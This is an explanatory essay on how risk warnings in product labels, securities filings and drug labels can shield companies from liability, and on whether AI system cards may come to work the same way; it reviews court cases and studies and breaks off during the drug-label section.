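# Risk disclosure as a liability shield: securities filings, drug labels, product warnings and AI system cards

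## How can warning people of a danger protect the company that warns them?

A risk disclosure is a company's public statement that something it makes, sells or does could cause harm. Companies include these statements in filings for investors, on drug labels, on tools and household goods and, more recently, in the reports that AI developers publish with new models. Besides informing readers, a disclosure can act as a liability shield, meaning that it defeats or weakens a legal claim for harm.

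Warning labels on a power saw protected the toolmaker Ryobi from liability. In February 1995 Wilson Hood bought a Ryobi miter saw in Maryland for home repairs. Ryobi warned in at least seven places, on the saw and in its manual, against running it without the blade guards. The next day Hood found that the guards kept the blade from passing through a piece of wood about four inches high, so he unscrewed them and kept sawing. About twenty minutes later the blade flew off, took part of his left thumb and gashed his right leg. Hood had read the manual and most of the labels. He said that he thought the guards were only meant to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade, and that he did not know the blade could come loose without them.

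Hood sued on two grounds. Failure to warn is the claim that a product was defective, or its maker negligent, because the maker did not adequately disclose a danger. Design defect is the claim that the maker should have built a safer product, whatever its warnings. (Negligence is a lack of reasonable care, which the injured person need not prove under strict liability, the main alternative.) On appeal, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1999), in *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation*, upheld the lower court's decision to rule for Ryobi on both claims without a trial. He wrote that Maryland did not require an "encyclopedic warning". A clear instruction that would have prevented the injury was enough, even though Ryobi had never explained that the blade might detach. The same few labels also defeated the design claim, because Hood had caused the accident by altering the saw against their plain instructions.

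### Three routes to protection

A warning can protect a company because courts treat the warned person as having accepted the risk, because the company has met a legal duty to warn, or because the company told the truth and so deceived nobody.

Acceptance of risk is easiest to see where it is written into a statute. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Equine and Farm Animal Activity Liability*, a riding business is not liable for injuries that result exclusively from the inherent risks of horses, such as an animal's unpredictable reaction to a sound. To qualify for this immunity, the business must post a warning sign in black letters at least three quarters of an inch high and print the same notice in its written contracts. Lawyers call this a safe harbor, meaning a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. The business is still liable for saddles and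 other gear that it knew or should have known were faulty, for failing to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the rider could manage the horse, and for wilful disregard of safety. Riders learn from the prescribed notice that the business is not liable, but not what a horse might do to them, which is odd if the notice is meant to inform them.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Georgia law presumed that visitors had assumed the risk of infection if a business posted a prescribed sign at its entrance in one-inch Arial type, though a claimant could try to rebut this. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 430* (2024) removed the sign requirement but kept the presumption, and the legislative tracker Plural Policy's *SB 430* (2024) records that the governor signed it on 22 April 2024. Because the protection continued without the sign, it is unlikely to have depended on what visitors learned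 from it.

Most makers of consumer products have no such statute to lean on. They argue that they met their duty to warn, as Ryobi did. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), a model instruction for juries, sets out what a claimant must prove:

- the company made, distributed or sold the product;
- it knew, or reasonably should have known, that the product was dangerous or likely to be dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse;
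- it knew, or reasonably should have known, that users would not realize the danger;
- it failed to warn of the danger adequately;
- a reasonable company in the same position would have warned;
- the claimant suffered harm, and the failure to warn was a substantial factor in it.

The claimant must prove every item on the list, so an adequate warning defeats the whole claim. California's strict-liability version, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), covers risks that were known or knowable from generally accepted science at the time of sale, and it also requires that the warning was missing or insufficient. Preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, can strengthen the company's position. A company that used federally prescribed wording may argue, as cigarette makers have, that a state jury cannot award damages for its failure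 to use words the jury would have preferred.

Deception claims differ because the injury may be purely financial. Mondaq's *Proceed With Caution When Warning Product Users* describes class actions in which buyers seek refunds, claiming that inadequate warnings misled them and that they would not have bought the product had they known the risk. A company that plainly disclosed the risk before the sale can point to that disclosure in its defense. The same reasoning matters most in securities law, where investors sue over what a company told them and Congress has added a safe harbor for forecasts that carry meaningful cautions.

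A seller can disclose everything truthfully and still choose what readers see first, so they may not take in the rest. *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities* gives the example of a food made with both whole-grain and white flour, whose maker highlights the whole grain and makes the mention of white flour hard to find. The paper defines manipulation as ordering disclosed information against its recipients' interests, and argues that this works even on rational readers who know about the tactic.

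A warning protects a company least against a design defect claim, in which the plaintiff argues that the danger should not have been there. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the test is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected, in foreseeable misuse as well as in intended use. Hood lost his design claim because he had altered the saw. Wilkinson acknowledged the worry of the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, that a manufacturer might escape liability for a dangerous product by putting warning labels on it. He also cited an earlier Maryland case against Sears, which had sold saws without blade guards. The court in that case found that advice such as keeping one's hands out of the blade's path was too vague to excuse the missing guards.

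European law limits this protection more broadly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) judges a product by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and its preamble says a company cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". *Safety Warnings* (Karnaukh, 2026) compares European law with American, English and Canadian law and concludes that a warning cannot excuse a manufacturing defect, because the buyer's right to a safe product would then shrink to a right to hear about the danger. Nor can a warning replace a reasonable safer design. Where nobody can reduce the risk any further, an adequate warning may be enough. A company has the most to gain from a warning in this last case, and the warning is also most defensible there because the product could not have been made safer.

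### The warning as proof that the company knew

A company that has published a warning about a danger can hardly deny later that it knew of the danger. Under California's negligence instruction, the claimant must prove that the company knew or reasonably should have known of the danger, and the company's own warning is obvious evidence of this. A warning against a particular misuse is also evidence that the company foresaw it.

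A warning that proves the company knew of a danger is less useful to the claimant if the injured user saw it, because it also supports the company's case that it warned adequately. Ryobi won in that position. Another customer had sued it over a similar accident in the mid-1980s, and Hood cited the suit to show that the company knew blades could detach and should have foreseen that buyers would remove the guards. The argument failed because Maryland imposes no duty to predict that a buyer will defy clear warnings. A company that discloses a danger only to investors, or in a technical document that few users open, is more exposed, because the claimant can use the document to prove knowledge and the company may get no credit for warning the injured person.

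How well a warning protects a company also depends on where the company is sued. Under the EU directive, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A maker that warned against that lapse would have put in writing that it foresaw it, without gaining the defence that Ryobi had in Maryland.

### Why each company warns too much

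Suppose a company is deciding whether to add one more line to a label. The numbers here are invented. Without the line there is a 0.1% chance that someone will suffer the injury, sue for failure to warn and win 10 million dollars. The line costs almost nothing to print and removes that chance. Its expected value to the company is

0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000.

The company adds the warning. It would do so even for far less likely dangers, because a one-in-a-million chance of the same $10 million judgment is still an expected loss of $10, and printing the warning costs almost nothing.

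If two million buyers each spend three seconds reading the new line, they lose about 1,670 hours between them, worth some 33,000 dollars at 20 dollars an hour. Buyers who give up on the longer list lose no time, but they may miss the one entry that would have kept them from losing a finger. If the line prevents no accidents, the company's 10,000 dollars is money that injured buyers would, on average, have collected, so society as a whole gains nothing from it.

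A company that left out the line to keep its label readable would bear the whole expected loss itself, while the benefit would go to its readers and in part to other companies, whose warnings would reach people less tired of warnings. So each company adds its lines, and the result is overwarning, in which labels list so many risks, or such remote ones, that people find it harder to notice those that matter. Lawsuits reinforce the habit, because after an accident the injured person can usually name a sentence that would have covered it, as Hood did. The judge in such a case considers one injured person and one missing sentence. The legal scholars James Henderson and Aaron Twerski observed in 1990 that the harms of overwarning are real but "not before the court."

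Bexis, who writes for a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers, has collected several decades of complaints about overwarning. In *Thomas v. Hoffmann-LaRoche* (1992), a federal appeals court feared that drug makers would list every possible risk to avoid liability and that physicians would then begin to ignore the lists. In 1993 the Food and Drug Administration told writers of medical device manuals that overwarning amounts to not warning at all. These complaints need some discounting because, as Bexis notes, defendants usually raise them, and overwarning gives defendants a reason for having left out the warning the claimant wanted. Most of the judges also assert the effect without measuring it, but a reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, writes that studies confirm "information overload" and "warnings dilution".

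Courts can weaken the incentive to add warnings by not requiring them for every risk. California's courts hold that a drug maker has no duty to warn of speculative or negligible risks, and Ryobi's short labels were enough under Maryland law. If such rulings cut the chance of losing in the invented example from 0.1% to 0.01%, the extra line would be worth 1,000 dollars, and the company would still print it.

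The company might decide against adding the new line if it could be used to prove that the company knew of the danger. If the line also raised the chance of losing some other 10-million-dollar claim by 0.2 percentage points, it would add 20,000 dollars in expected costs and leave the company 10,000 dollars worse off overall. The company could stay silent, or it could choose words broad enough to cover the danger but too general to record what its engineers had found. That gives it a reason to write boilerplate, text so general or so widely copied that readers learn little from it about the particular company or product. Vague wording can also hurt the company, as Sears discovered.

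### The claim about AI, in three steps

A system card is a developer's report on an AI model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. Some developers and some laws use the term "model card" instead. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also disclose risks in safety reports and, when they sell shares to the public, in prospectuses. The claim that these documents are becoming liability shields has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

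1. The documents become routine. The evidence would be text that repeats from model to model and company to company and does not change when the risks do.
2. They gain legal protective force. This requires court rulings in which a published warning defeats a claim, or statutes that grant protection in return for publication.
3. They lower the pressure to act, meaning the legal, regulatory, commercial and public cost that a company faces if it leaves a known risk unreduced. Here the evidence has to come from what regulators, customers, investors and the developers themselves do after an admission.

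Any one of these can be true without the others. A system card could turn into boilerplate and still be worthless as a defence. This could happen in Europe, where the new directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The rules will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). A legislature could also reserve legal protection for reports that are specific and candid, so a system card could work as a defence without becoming boilerplate.

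A warning can raise or lower the pressure on a developer outside court. A developer might win its cases because it gave a warning, yet face angrier customers and stricter regulators because of what it had admitted. It is also possible that the warning wouldn't help in court, but that the public would stop asking for a remedy after hearing the danger described so often and so frankly.

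## Do the risk factors in securities filings protect companies, and has that made them boilerplate?

Most companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 1A of the report lists risk factors, which are things that could harm the company and so its investors. The SEC wants the list so that people can judge how risky the shares are. The company can also use it as a defense. After a sharp fall in the share price, investors often sue over managers' optimistic statements, and the company can answer that it had warned them.

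Most of these suits rest on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids deception in buying and selling securities. Investors must show that the company misstated something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. They must also show that the company intended to deceive them, though the appeals courts also accept recklessness. A forecast that turns out wrong is not necessarily a lie, but it is easy to attack afterwards, and the law on cautionary language developed in response to that problem.

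### From "bespeaks caution" to the 1995 statute

The SEC kept forecasts out of company filings until the 1970s. In 1979 it adopted rules protecting forecasts that managers made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The rules did little for defendants because a judge had to look into the facts before deciding whether managers had acted in good faith (Horwich 2010, *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*). That required discovery, the expensive stage of a lawsuit in which the two sides hand over documents and answer questions.

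Judges meanwhile developed a faster defense called "bespeaks caution". They reasoned that if a document surrounds a forecast with enough warnings, no sensible investor would rely on the forecast, so it is not material and misleads nobody. In 1993 a federal appeals court used this reasoning to end a suit over the projections in a prospectus for a Trump casino. A judge can apply the doctrine without discovery, by comparing the forecast with the warnings.

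Congress put a similar defense into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 (PSLRA). Under the U.S. Code, a company is not liable in a private suit for a forward-looking statement if any one of these conditions holds:

- the company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors which could make the results materially different;
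- the statement was immaterial;
- the investors fail to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

Forward-looking statements include projections of revenue and earnings, management's plans, and the assumptions behind either. Investors suing over a forecast must prove actual knowledge that it was false or misleading, not just the recklessness that is enough in an ordinary fraud suit. The safe harbor applies only to private suits, so the SEC can still bring a case over the same forecast. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements*, a law firm's guide for companies, calls the PSLRA's pause in discovery a major advantage, since the cost of discovery is often the main reason companies settle.

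### One failed forecast

Baxter International, a maker of medical products, told investors from November 2001 onwards that its revenue would grow in 2002 by a percentage in the "low teens". On 18 July 2002 it published second-quarter results that fell short of analysts' expectations, and its shares dropped from $43 to $32. Investors sued, claiming that Baxter had known the forecast was too rosy. They alleged, among other things, that one division had missed its internal budgets for years, that Baxter had closed the plants that made its dialysis products most cheaply, and that a sterility failure in March 2002 had cost it more than $10 million. The trial judge dismissed the suit under the safe harbor. Easterbrook (2004), in *Asher v. Baxter International*, reviewed that decision for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The test runs in this order:

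1. Does the statute cover the company and the occasion? Baxter already filed regular reports with the SEC and was not selling shares to the public for the first time, so it did.
2. Was the statement about the future? Baxter called its figures "commitments", which Easterbrook found a strange word, since no company can compel its customers to buy. Both sides accepted that these were forecasts.
3. Did a caution accompany the forecast? Baxter's press releases only pointed to the warnings in its SEC filings, and its executives did not do even that when they spoke to analysts. This did not matter, because none of the investors claimed to have read or heard the forecasts. They argued that the forecasts had inflated the market price they paid. Easterbrook replied that if the price carried the forecasts to them, it carried Baxter's published warnings too.
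4. Was the caution meaningful? This question decided the appeal.
5. If the caution fails, did an executive officer know that the forecast was false or misleading? The investors would have to prove it, and Easterbrook did not reach this question.

Baxter had warned about interest rates, economic conditions, competition, manufacturing capacity, regulators, exchange rates and a particular line of dialyzers. The investors objected that none of this covered the problems they had listed. Easterbrook answered that the law does not require a company to foresee what will go wrong. He also refused to call the warnings boilerplate, because they at least discussed Baxter's own business. But he rejected Baxter's argument that this was enough, because any company could then list its lines of business, say that there might be trouble in any of them, and leave out an obvious and serious danger.

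Baxter had to name the main risks it faced when it made the forecast, and a judge could not tell from the documents whether it had done so. Baxter also had not changed the wording of its warnings when it closed the plants or after the sterility failure. So Easterbrook sent the case back for discovery, an expense Congress had meant to spare companies with good warnings.

He acknowledged that a safe harbor matters only if the company's disclosures were misleading or incomplete, and that whenever they were, investors can say the caution must have been inadequate too. Baxter could have given a more helpful caution by publishing its assumptions or saying that growth might land anywhere between 8% and 18%. The statute requires neither, and he thought some details would help Baxter's rivals more than its shareholders.

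WLF, an advocacy group that had backed Baxter, wrote in its notice *Baxter International Inc. v. Asher* (2005) that the ruling "eviscerates" the safe harbor and that the Supreme Court had declined to review it. The suits were still before the appeals court when Easterbrook (2007) wrote about them again, more than three years after the ruling. An article from the law firm Paul, Weiss says that fears the ruling would destroy the safe harbor had not come true, though its writer was among those who had expected the ruling to stay narrow.

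### Weaker cautions that still won

Five years before the Baxter ruling, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, had required less of a company. Ivax, a maker of generic drugs, announced in August 1996 that its unusual troubles were behind it, and on 30 September it predicted a quarterly loss of $43 million. In November it reported a loss of $179 million, of which $104 million came from a writedown of goodwill, the part of the price paid for other businesses that exceeds the value of their separate assets. Neither earlier press release had mentioned a possible writedown.

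In *Harris v. Ivax Corporation*, Cox (1999) upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit. Ivax's warnings described in detail what could go wrong, and Cox held that investors have enough notice if the risks they were warned about were about as serious as the one that came true. A judge can make that comparison from the press releases alone, whereas Easterbrook's test depends on which risks were most important when the company made its forecast, and the best evidence of that is in the company's own files.

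American Express won *Slayton v. American Express* even though the court found its cautionary language inadequate, according to a 2010 account by Cydney Posner, a lawyer at the firm Cooley. The company had lost $123 million on high-yield bonds and related investments in 2000 and another $182 million in the first quarter of 2001. In its quarterly report of 15 May 2001, it said it expected the losses to be substantially lower for the rest of the year. Its chief executive had learned earlier that month that more losses were coming, though nobody yet knew how large they would be. In July the company wrote the portfolio down by $826 million.

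American Express had warned in its quarterly report of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector". The Second Circuit, which covers New York, thought this was close to saying that if the portfolio deteriorated, there would be losses in the portfolio. The company had also kept the wording of an earlier press release, although its managers had since learned more. The investors still lost because they could not show that the managers actually knew they were misleading investors. Management appeared to be trying in good faith to work out the size of the losses, and the investors suggested no motive for misleading anyone.

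### Can a caution protect a lie?

In a brief summarized by the law firm Pillsbury, the SEC argued in the American Express case that a person who makes a forecast implies that they believe it, have a reasonable basis for it, and know of no undisclosed facts that seriously undermine it. In its view, someone who knows that any of these is untrue has actual knowledge that the forecast is misleading, even though the events have not yet happened.

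Courts and commentators disagree about whether good warnings still provide protection when managers have that knowledge. In Cox, the court held that with a meaningful caution "the defendants' state of mind is irrelevant", and cited a congressional report with instructions that courts not examine it. Horwich reaches the same conclusion from the statute's text and history, though he allows that Congress might have had policy reasons to write it differently. In his reading, a caution remains meaningful even if the company knowingly left out the risk that made the forecast unlikely to come true.

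Brinker (2012), in *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"*, objects that on this view a forecast that comes with a caution can never be a fraud. He would treat a caution as meaningful only if it is specific to the company, fits the particular forecast and reasonably reveals any knowledge the company has that the forecast is false. He thinks honest companies have little to fear from this test, because investors must already allege facts that strongly suggest the company knew the forecast was false before a suit can go forward.

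Suppose that a manufacturer forecasts 12% growth although its managers know that a customer that accounts for a fifth of its sales has just cancelled. The manufacturer warns at length about exchange rates, new regulation and factory capacity, but doesn't mention customers. Horwich would ask only whether the listed factors were important, so the company might well escape liability. Brinker would let investors use the managers' knowledge to argue that the warnings were inadequate. Under Easterbrook's test, investors would probably get discovery because the warnings omitted the largest risk at the time, and they would then find the cancellation.

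Horwich has the stronger argument on the text. Congress joined the two defenses with "or", and a company without actual knowledge is already protected. If actual knowledge always made a caution ineffective, the caution would protect almost nobody who needed it. Brinker's rule partly avoids this problem, because a company that disclosed what it knew would keep its protection. But such a company has hardly misled anyone, so it would seldom need a safe harbor.

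The SEC raised a narrower objection after Cox's ruling, arguing that a caution cannot be meaningful if the company knowingly omits a fact far more important than any factor on the list. The Eleventh Circuit, in its order refusing to rehear *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (2000), replied only that nobody had made this argument earlier and that the court had not considered it. The Second Circuit also left the point open in the American Express case.

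### Where the protection runs out

The statutory safe harbor does not cover some forecasts, however good the warnings are. The U.S. Code excludes forecasts in financial statements that follow standard accounting rules, forecasts in takeover bids to shareholders, and forecasts by companies that a court or agency found in breach of the antifraud rules in the previous three years. It also excludes forecasts made in initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public. The part of the Code that governs the sale of new securities contains the same exclusion, so a developer such as Anthropic would have to go public without this protection.

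A company in that position can still use the bespeaks caution doctrine and the SEC's 1979 rules. It needs them more than an established company does, because an issuer can be liable for a material error in its offering documents even if it was not at fault. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Amanda Rose wrote that the exclusion prevents nearly all public projections by management in initial offerings, and that this harms investors. On her account, buyers get warnings with almost no forecasts to weigh them against, although Congress may have meant to protect them from unproven companies' optimistic forecasts.

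Statements about the present are also outside the safe harbor. On 30 September 1996, Ivax listed five things that would affect its results, including the bankruptcy filing of a customer that owed it about $16 million. If that statement had been false, a warning about the future would not have protected Ivax. But the investors complained about what the list left out, and Cox treated the whole list as forward-looking because it mixed known facts with assumptions. He admitted that this might create a loophole for misleading omissions.

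A company faces more legal risk when it warns that something might happen after it already has. In the American Express case, the SEC argued that such a warning is misleading and so cannot be meaningful. The Second Circuit agreed with the principle but thought the company had known only of a possible deterioration. In 2025 the same court applied similar reasoning to Peloton, the exercise bike maker, according to a June 2026 review of recent cases by the law firm Katten. Peloton had warned that it might have excess inventory and need to sell it at a discount. Investors plausibly alleged that it already had the excess inventory and was already discounting, so the court let their claim proceed. The court did not decide whether the safe harbor applied.

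The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the western United States, did decide that question in February 2026, in a case against the toymaker Funko. Funko had warned that it could suffer inventory problems and failures of its warehouse and computer systems. Investors alleged that these were already happening when it gave the warning. The court reasoned that warning of something as a future risk implies that it has not happened yet. That implication is a statement about the present, so the safe harbor does not protect it.

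The best-known dispute of this kind concerned Facebook's annual report for 2016, in which the company warned that other parties might improperly obtain or misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business. Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data from a large number of users. It argued that the warning concerned future harm to the business, which came only when the scandal became public in 2018. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let the shareholders' claim over the warning proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on the case.

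Some courts read risk factors differently. Katten quotes the Sixth Circuit's 2015 decision in a case about the restaurant group Yum! Brands, which said that risk disclosures warn of future harms and "are not meant to educate investors on what harms are currently affecting the company". In 2024, a trial judge in New York observed that successful fraud claims over the text of a risk warning are fairly uncommon. Even so, the recent rulings give companies a reason to check each "may" and "could" against what their staff know on the day of filing.

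Another New York court ruled in February 2026 that a company can describe a risk correctly and still mislead people about how large it is. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, had told investors that a shift toward cheaper products would lower its profit margins. It had not told them how much the margins on its two product types already differed, and the court let the claim proceed.

Including a number in a warning can create a separate legal risk. A judge in an earlier case compared two warnings about costs. If a company warns that "input prices may rise next quarter", readers learn nothing about current prices. If it warns that the price of its main input may rise above $5, they could conclude that the price is now $4.99 or less. The second warning therefore implies a claim about the current price, and the company can be sued if that claim is false. A lawyer who reads these cases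 could reasonably advise a client to quantify existing problems but stay vague about future ones.

### Do judges reward long and vague warnings?

The committee report on the 1995 statute said that boilerplate would not be protected, and the SEC has told companies for years to keep risk factors short and specific. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) tests whether judges and SEC staff treat companies that follow this advice more favorably. The figures here come from its August 2018 draft.

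The researchers collected 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge, ruling on a request to dismiss the case, explicitly decided whether the company's cautions were adequate. They matched these to 231 firm-years, each representing one company's annual report for one year. They measured the length of each risk factor section in words. They also used software to count the people, organizations, places, dates and amounts it named, and treated a shortage of these as non-specificity. They measured standardization as the share of words in sentences built from phrases common in the company's industry. For length and non-specificity, they compared each company with the one whose business description was most similar. In a separate sample of 33,725 firm-years, they identified which companies had received an SEC letter criticizing their risk factors.

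| Feature of the text | Chance that a judge finds the caution inadequate | Chance of a critical SEC letter |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Lower, but less clearly once the topics are held constant | No link |
| Less specific | Lower | Slightly lower, but not once standardization is taken into account |
| More standardized | No clear link | Lower |

Going from a fairly short section (the first quartile) to a fairly long one (the third) lowered the chance of a ruling of inadequacy by 7.6%. The same increase in non-specificity lowered it by 13.7%. Going from less to more standardized text lowered the chance of an SEC letter by about 0.5%. The draft calls this last effect modest, but if the figure means half a percentage point, as such estimates usually do, it removes about a tenth of the risk, because only 4.8% of firm-years (1,607) drew a letter.

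Judges' opinions suggest some reasons why risk factors become long and standardized. When judges found a caution inadequate, they most often said that the company had left out a material risk, and a longer or broader list is less likely to omit one. One judge noted approvingly that Motorola's risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had already approved. Rulings like that give lawyers a reason to copy approved language, even though the study found no clear link between standardized text and judges' rulings.

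The SEC's letters also encourage companies to add risk factors. The researchers read 200 of these letters, chosen at random. The most common complaint was a lack of specificity, consistent with the SEC's advice. But the staff asked for an additional risk factor in 57 letters and for the removal of one in only 7. In another 40, they asked the company to delete qualifying language.

These results are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge in the draft. Companies with longer and vaguer sections may have had better warnings in some way that the researchers did not measure. Length could help because a longer list tells investors about more risks. The sample also contains only companies that investors sued, so if strong warnings discourage suits, many of the best ones never reached a judge. The result for vagueness is harder to explain away, since it held up after the researchers controlled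 for the topics each company discussed.

It is also hard to reconcile with the advice of practicing lawyers. Katten tells companies to write specific and current risk factors, and cites MongoDB, a database company that won a dismissal in April 2026. The judge praised MongoDB's warnings about Atlas, its main product, as company-specific. But the passages Katten quotes include no customer names, dates or amounts, so the researchers' software would probably have scored them as rather vague. A company seems able to satisfy a judge by tying a warning to its own products while keeping it broad enough to cover almost any cause of disappointing sales.

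### Why the lists keep growing

From 1996 to 2005, established companies could choose whether to include risk factors in their annual reports, and the safe harbor was the main legal reason to do so. In 2005 the SEC made risk factors compulsory for all but smaller companies. It told companies to describe their most significant risks in plain English, without boilerplate, and to provide quarterly updates when the risks changed materially. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) uses this change to compare the risk factors companies wrote voluntarily, for legal protection, with those they were required to write.

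One study compared the risk factors in annual reports from 1996 to 2010 for companies at high and low risk of a securities fraud suit. While disclosure was voluntary, the high-risk companies wrote longer risk factors, changed the text more from year to year and used more readable language. Their risk factors also gave investors more information about how volatile the shares would be in the following year. After disclosure became mandatory in 2005, the low-risk companies wrote and revised more, and their language became easier to read, so the two groups' disclosures became more alike. The difference in how much information they gave investors was no longer statistically detectable.

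This complicates the idea that legal protection produces boilerplate. When disclosure was voluntary, the companies with the most to gain from the safe harbor wrote better warnings, at least by these measures. Requiring every company to publish a list may have done more than legal protection to make the lists alike. But the period after 2005 also includes the financial crisis, when the link between a company's warnings and its share price could have changed for reasons unrelated to the requirement.

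Legal protection helps explain why the lists get longer. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, an earlier version of the same work, found that companies add cautionary language when their litigation risk rises but do not remove it when the risk falls. The incentive that lengthens product labels would have the same effect here. Deleting a warning may be worse for a company than never having included it, because investors can ask why the company removed it shortly before things went wrong.

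Copying makes risk factors more uniform. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* cites a director at one of the four largest accounting firms, who said his firm keeps a database of companies' risk factors to help clients draft their own. The firm also stores the SEC's critical letters and uses them to estimate how likely a client is to receive one. Text that has passed review at one company can then appear in its competitors' filings. This fits the finding that the SEC's staff were less likely to criticize wording common within an industry, though not wording so general that it appeared across all industries.

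The SEC's current rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, discourages generic risk factors but allows them. Companies must describe the "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky, each under a descriptive heading, and put any generic ones at the end of the section as "general risk factors". This placement may help readers skip the generic text, but it gives companies' lawyers no reason to delete it.

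### What investors still learn

Investors react to risk factors, particularly specific ones. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* reviews several studies that found this. Hope, Hu and Lu reported in 2016 that share prices respond more strongly to specific risk factors, and that analysts assess a company's risk better when they have them. Gaulin found in 2017 that risk factors can predict bad events at the company that discloses them. These findings suggest that not all of the section is legal padding. But the response may be fading, since Beatty, Cheng and Zhang reported in 2018 that the market's reaction to unexpected risk disclosures had declined in recent years.

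A risk warning can become less informative once every company gives it. Investors learn something about a company from a warning about hackers when only some companies include one, but they learn much less once a company has to explain to its lawyers why it is leaving the warning out.

Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that increases in risk disclosure went with a higher cost of capital, the return that investors demand for their money. Part of that increase may reflect the risk itself rather than its disclosure. But if investors do demand a higher return after reading about a risk, the disclosure that helps the company in court also gives its managers a financial reason to reduce the risk. That reason is weaker when the disclosure is generic enough to appear in any competitor's filing.

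## When does a drug label protect the manufacturer?

Investors can read a company's risk factors before buying its shares, but patients usually rely on a doctor to have read the warnings about a prescription drug, and US law is built around that reliance. Legally, a drug's label includes the sticker on the bottle, the document that tells prescribers about the drug's uses, doses and dangers, and the written material that patients receive at the pharmacy.

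Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which nearly all states follow, the manufacturer owes its warning to the prescriber. The patient cannot get the drug without the prescriber, who knows the patient's history and has the training to weigh the risks. If the manufacturer warned the prescriber adequately, the patient's failure-to-warn claim usually fails, even if nobody passed the warning on. (The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would give professionals who use AI tools a similar role.)

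### One patient's claim

In December 2004 a doctor prescribed Clinoril, a brand-name painkiller, for Karen Bartlett's sore shoulder. Her pharmacist gave her the generic version, sulindac, made by Mutual Pharmaceutical. She soon developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare reaction that destroyed more than 60% of her skin or left it as open wounds. She spent months in an induced coma, had 12 eye operations and is now nearly blind. She sued Mutual for failure to warn and design defect, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013).

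In a failure-to-warn claim like Bartlett's, a court first asks whether the warning was adequate for a doctor. Mutual's label for sulindac mentioned "severe skin reactions" and fatalities, and the package insert listed toxic epidermal necrolysis as a possible adverse reaction. Mutual could argue that any doctor would understand these warnings. Bartlett could answer that in 2005, after she fell ill, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a more explicit warning for sulindac and all similar painkillers.

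The trial judge dismissed Bartlett's failure-to-warn claim because her doctor admitted that he had read neither the box label nor the insert. To prove causation, she had to show that a better warning would have changed what he did. Some states presume that a doctor would have heeded an adequate warning, but an admission like this one is strong evidence against that presumption.

The company wins if the doctor read an adequate warning. Oddly, it can also win if the doctor read nothing, because no wording would have made a difference. The patient's case is strongest when the doctor read a poor warning and would have prescribed something else after reading a better one.

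Bartlett still had her design claim, and after a two-week trial a jury awarded her more than $21 million. Mutual appealed, arguing that federal law preempted, or overrode, the state law behind the verdict. The Supreme Court had already decided two cases on that question, one about a brand-name drug and one about a generic.

### Approval by the FDA is not a complete defense

Wyeth's label was much more explicit than Mutual's, but Wyeth still lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to her clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea, by "IV push", an injection straight into a vein. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated first her right hand and then her forearm.

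Wyeth had described this danger on the label, including gangrene that required amputation, and had advised that it was "usually preferable" to give such drugs through the tubing of a working drip. A drip removes almost all of the danger, because the saline will not flow properly unless the needle is in a vein. But Wyeth had not specifically warned about IV push.

The jury in Wyeth v. Levine found that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury, even though the physician assistant had exceeded the recommended dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain. It set damages at $7.4 million, which the court reduced because the clinic had already settled. Wyeth's label explained the danger at length but was vague about how to avoid it. Ryobi, which won its case, had told saw users plainly what to do without explaining why. The two cases arose under different states' laws, but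 they suggest that a plain instruction can protect a company better than a vivid description of the harm.

Wyeth argued that it could not have changed the label without breaking federal law, because the FDA had approved the wording. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, replied that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. An FDA rule lets a brand-name maker add or strengthen a warning as soon as it applies for the change, without waiting for approval. The FDA had limited the rule to changes based on newly acquired information, which includes new analyses of old reports. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and Wyeth had learned of the first in 1967. Stevens said the company could escape liability only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, and Wyeth had none.

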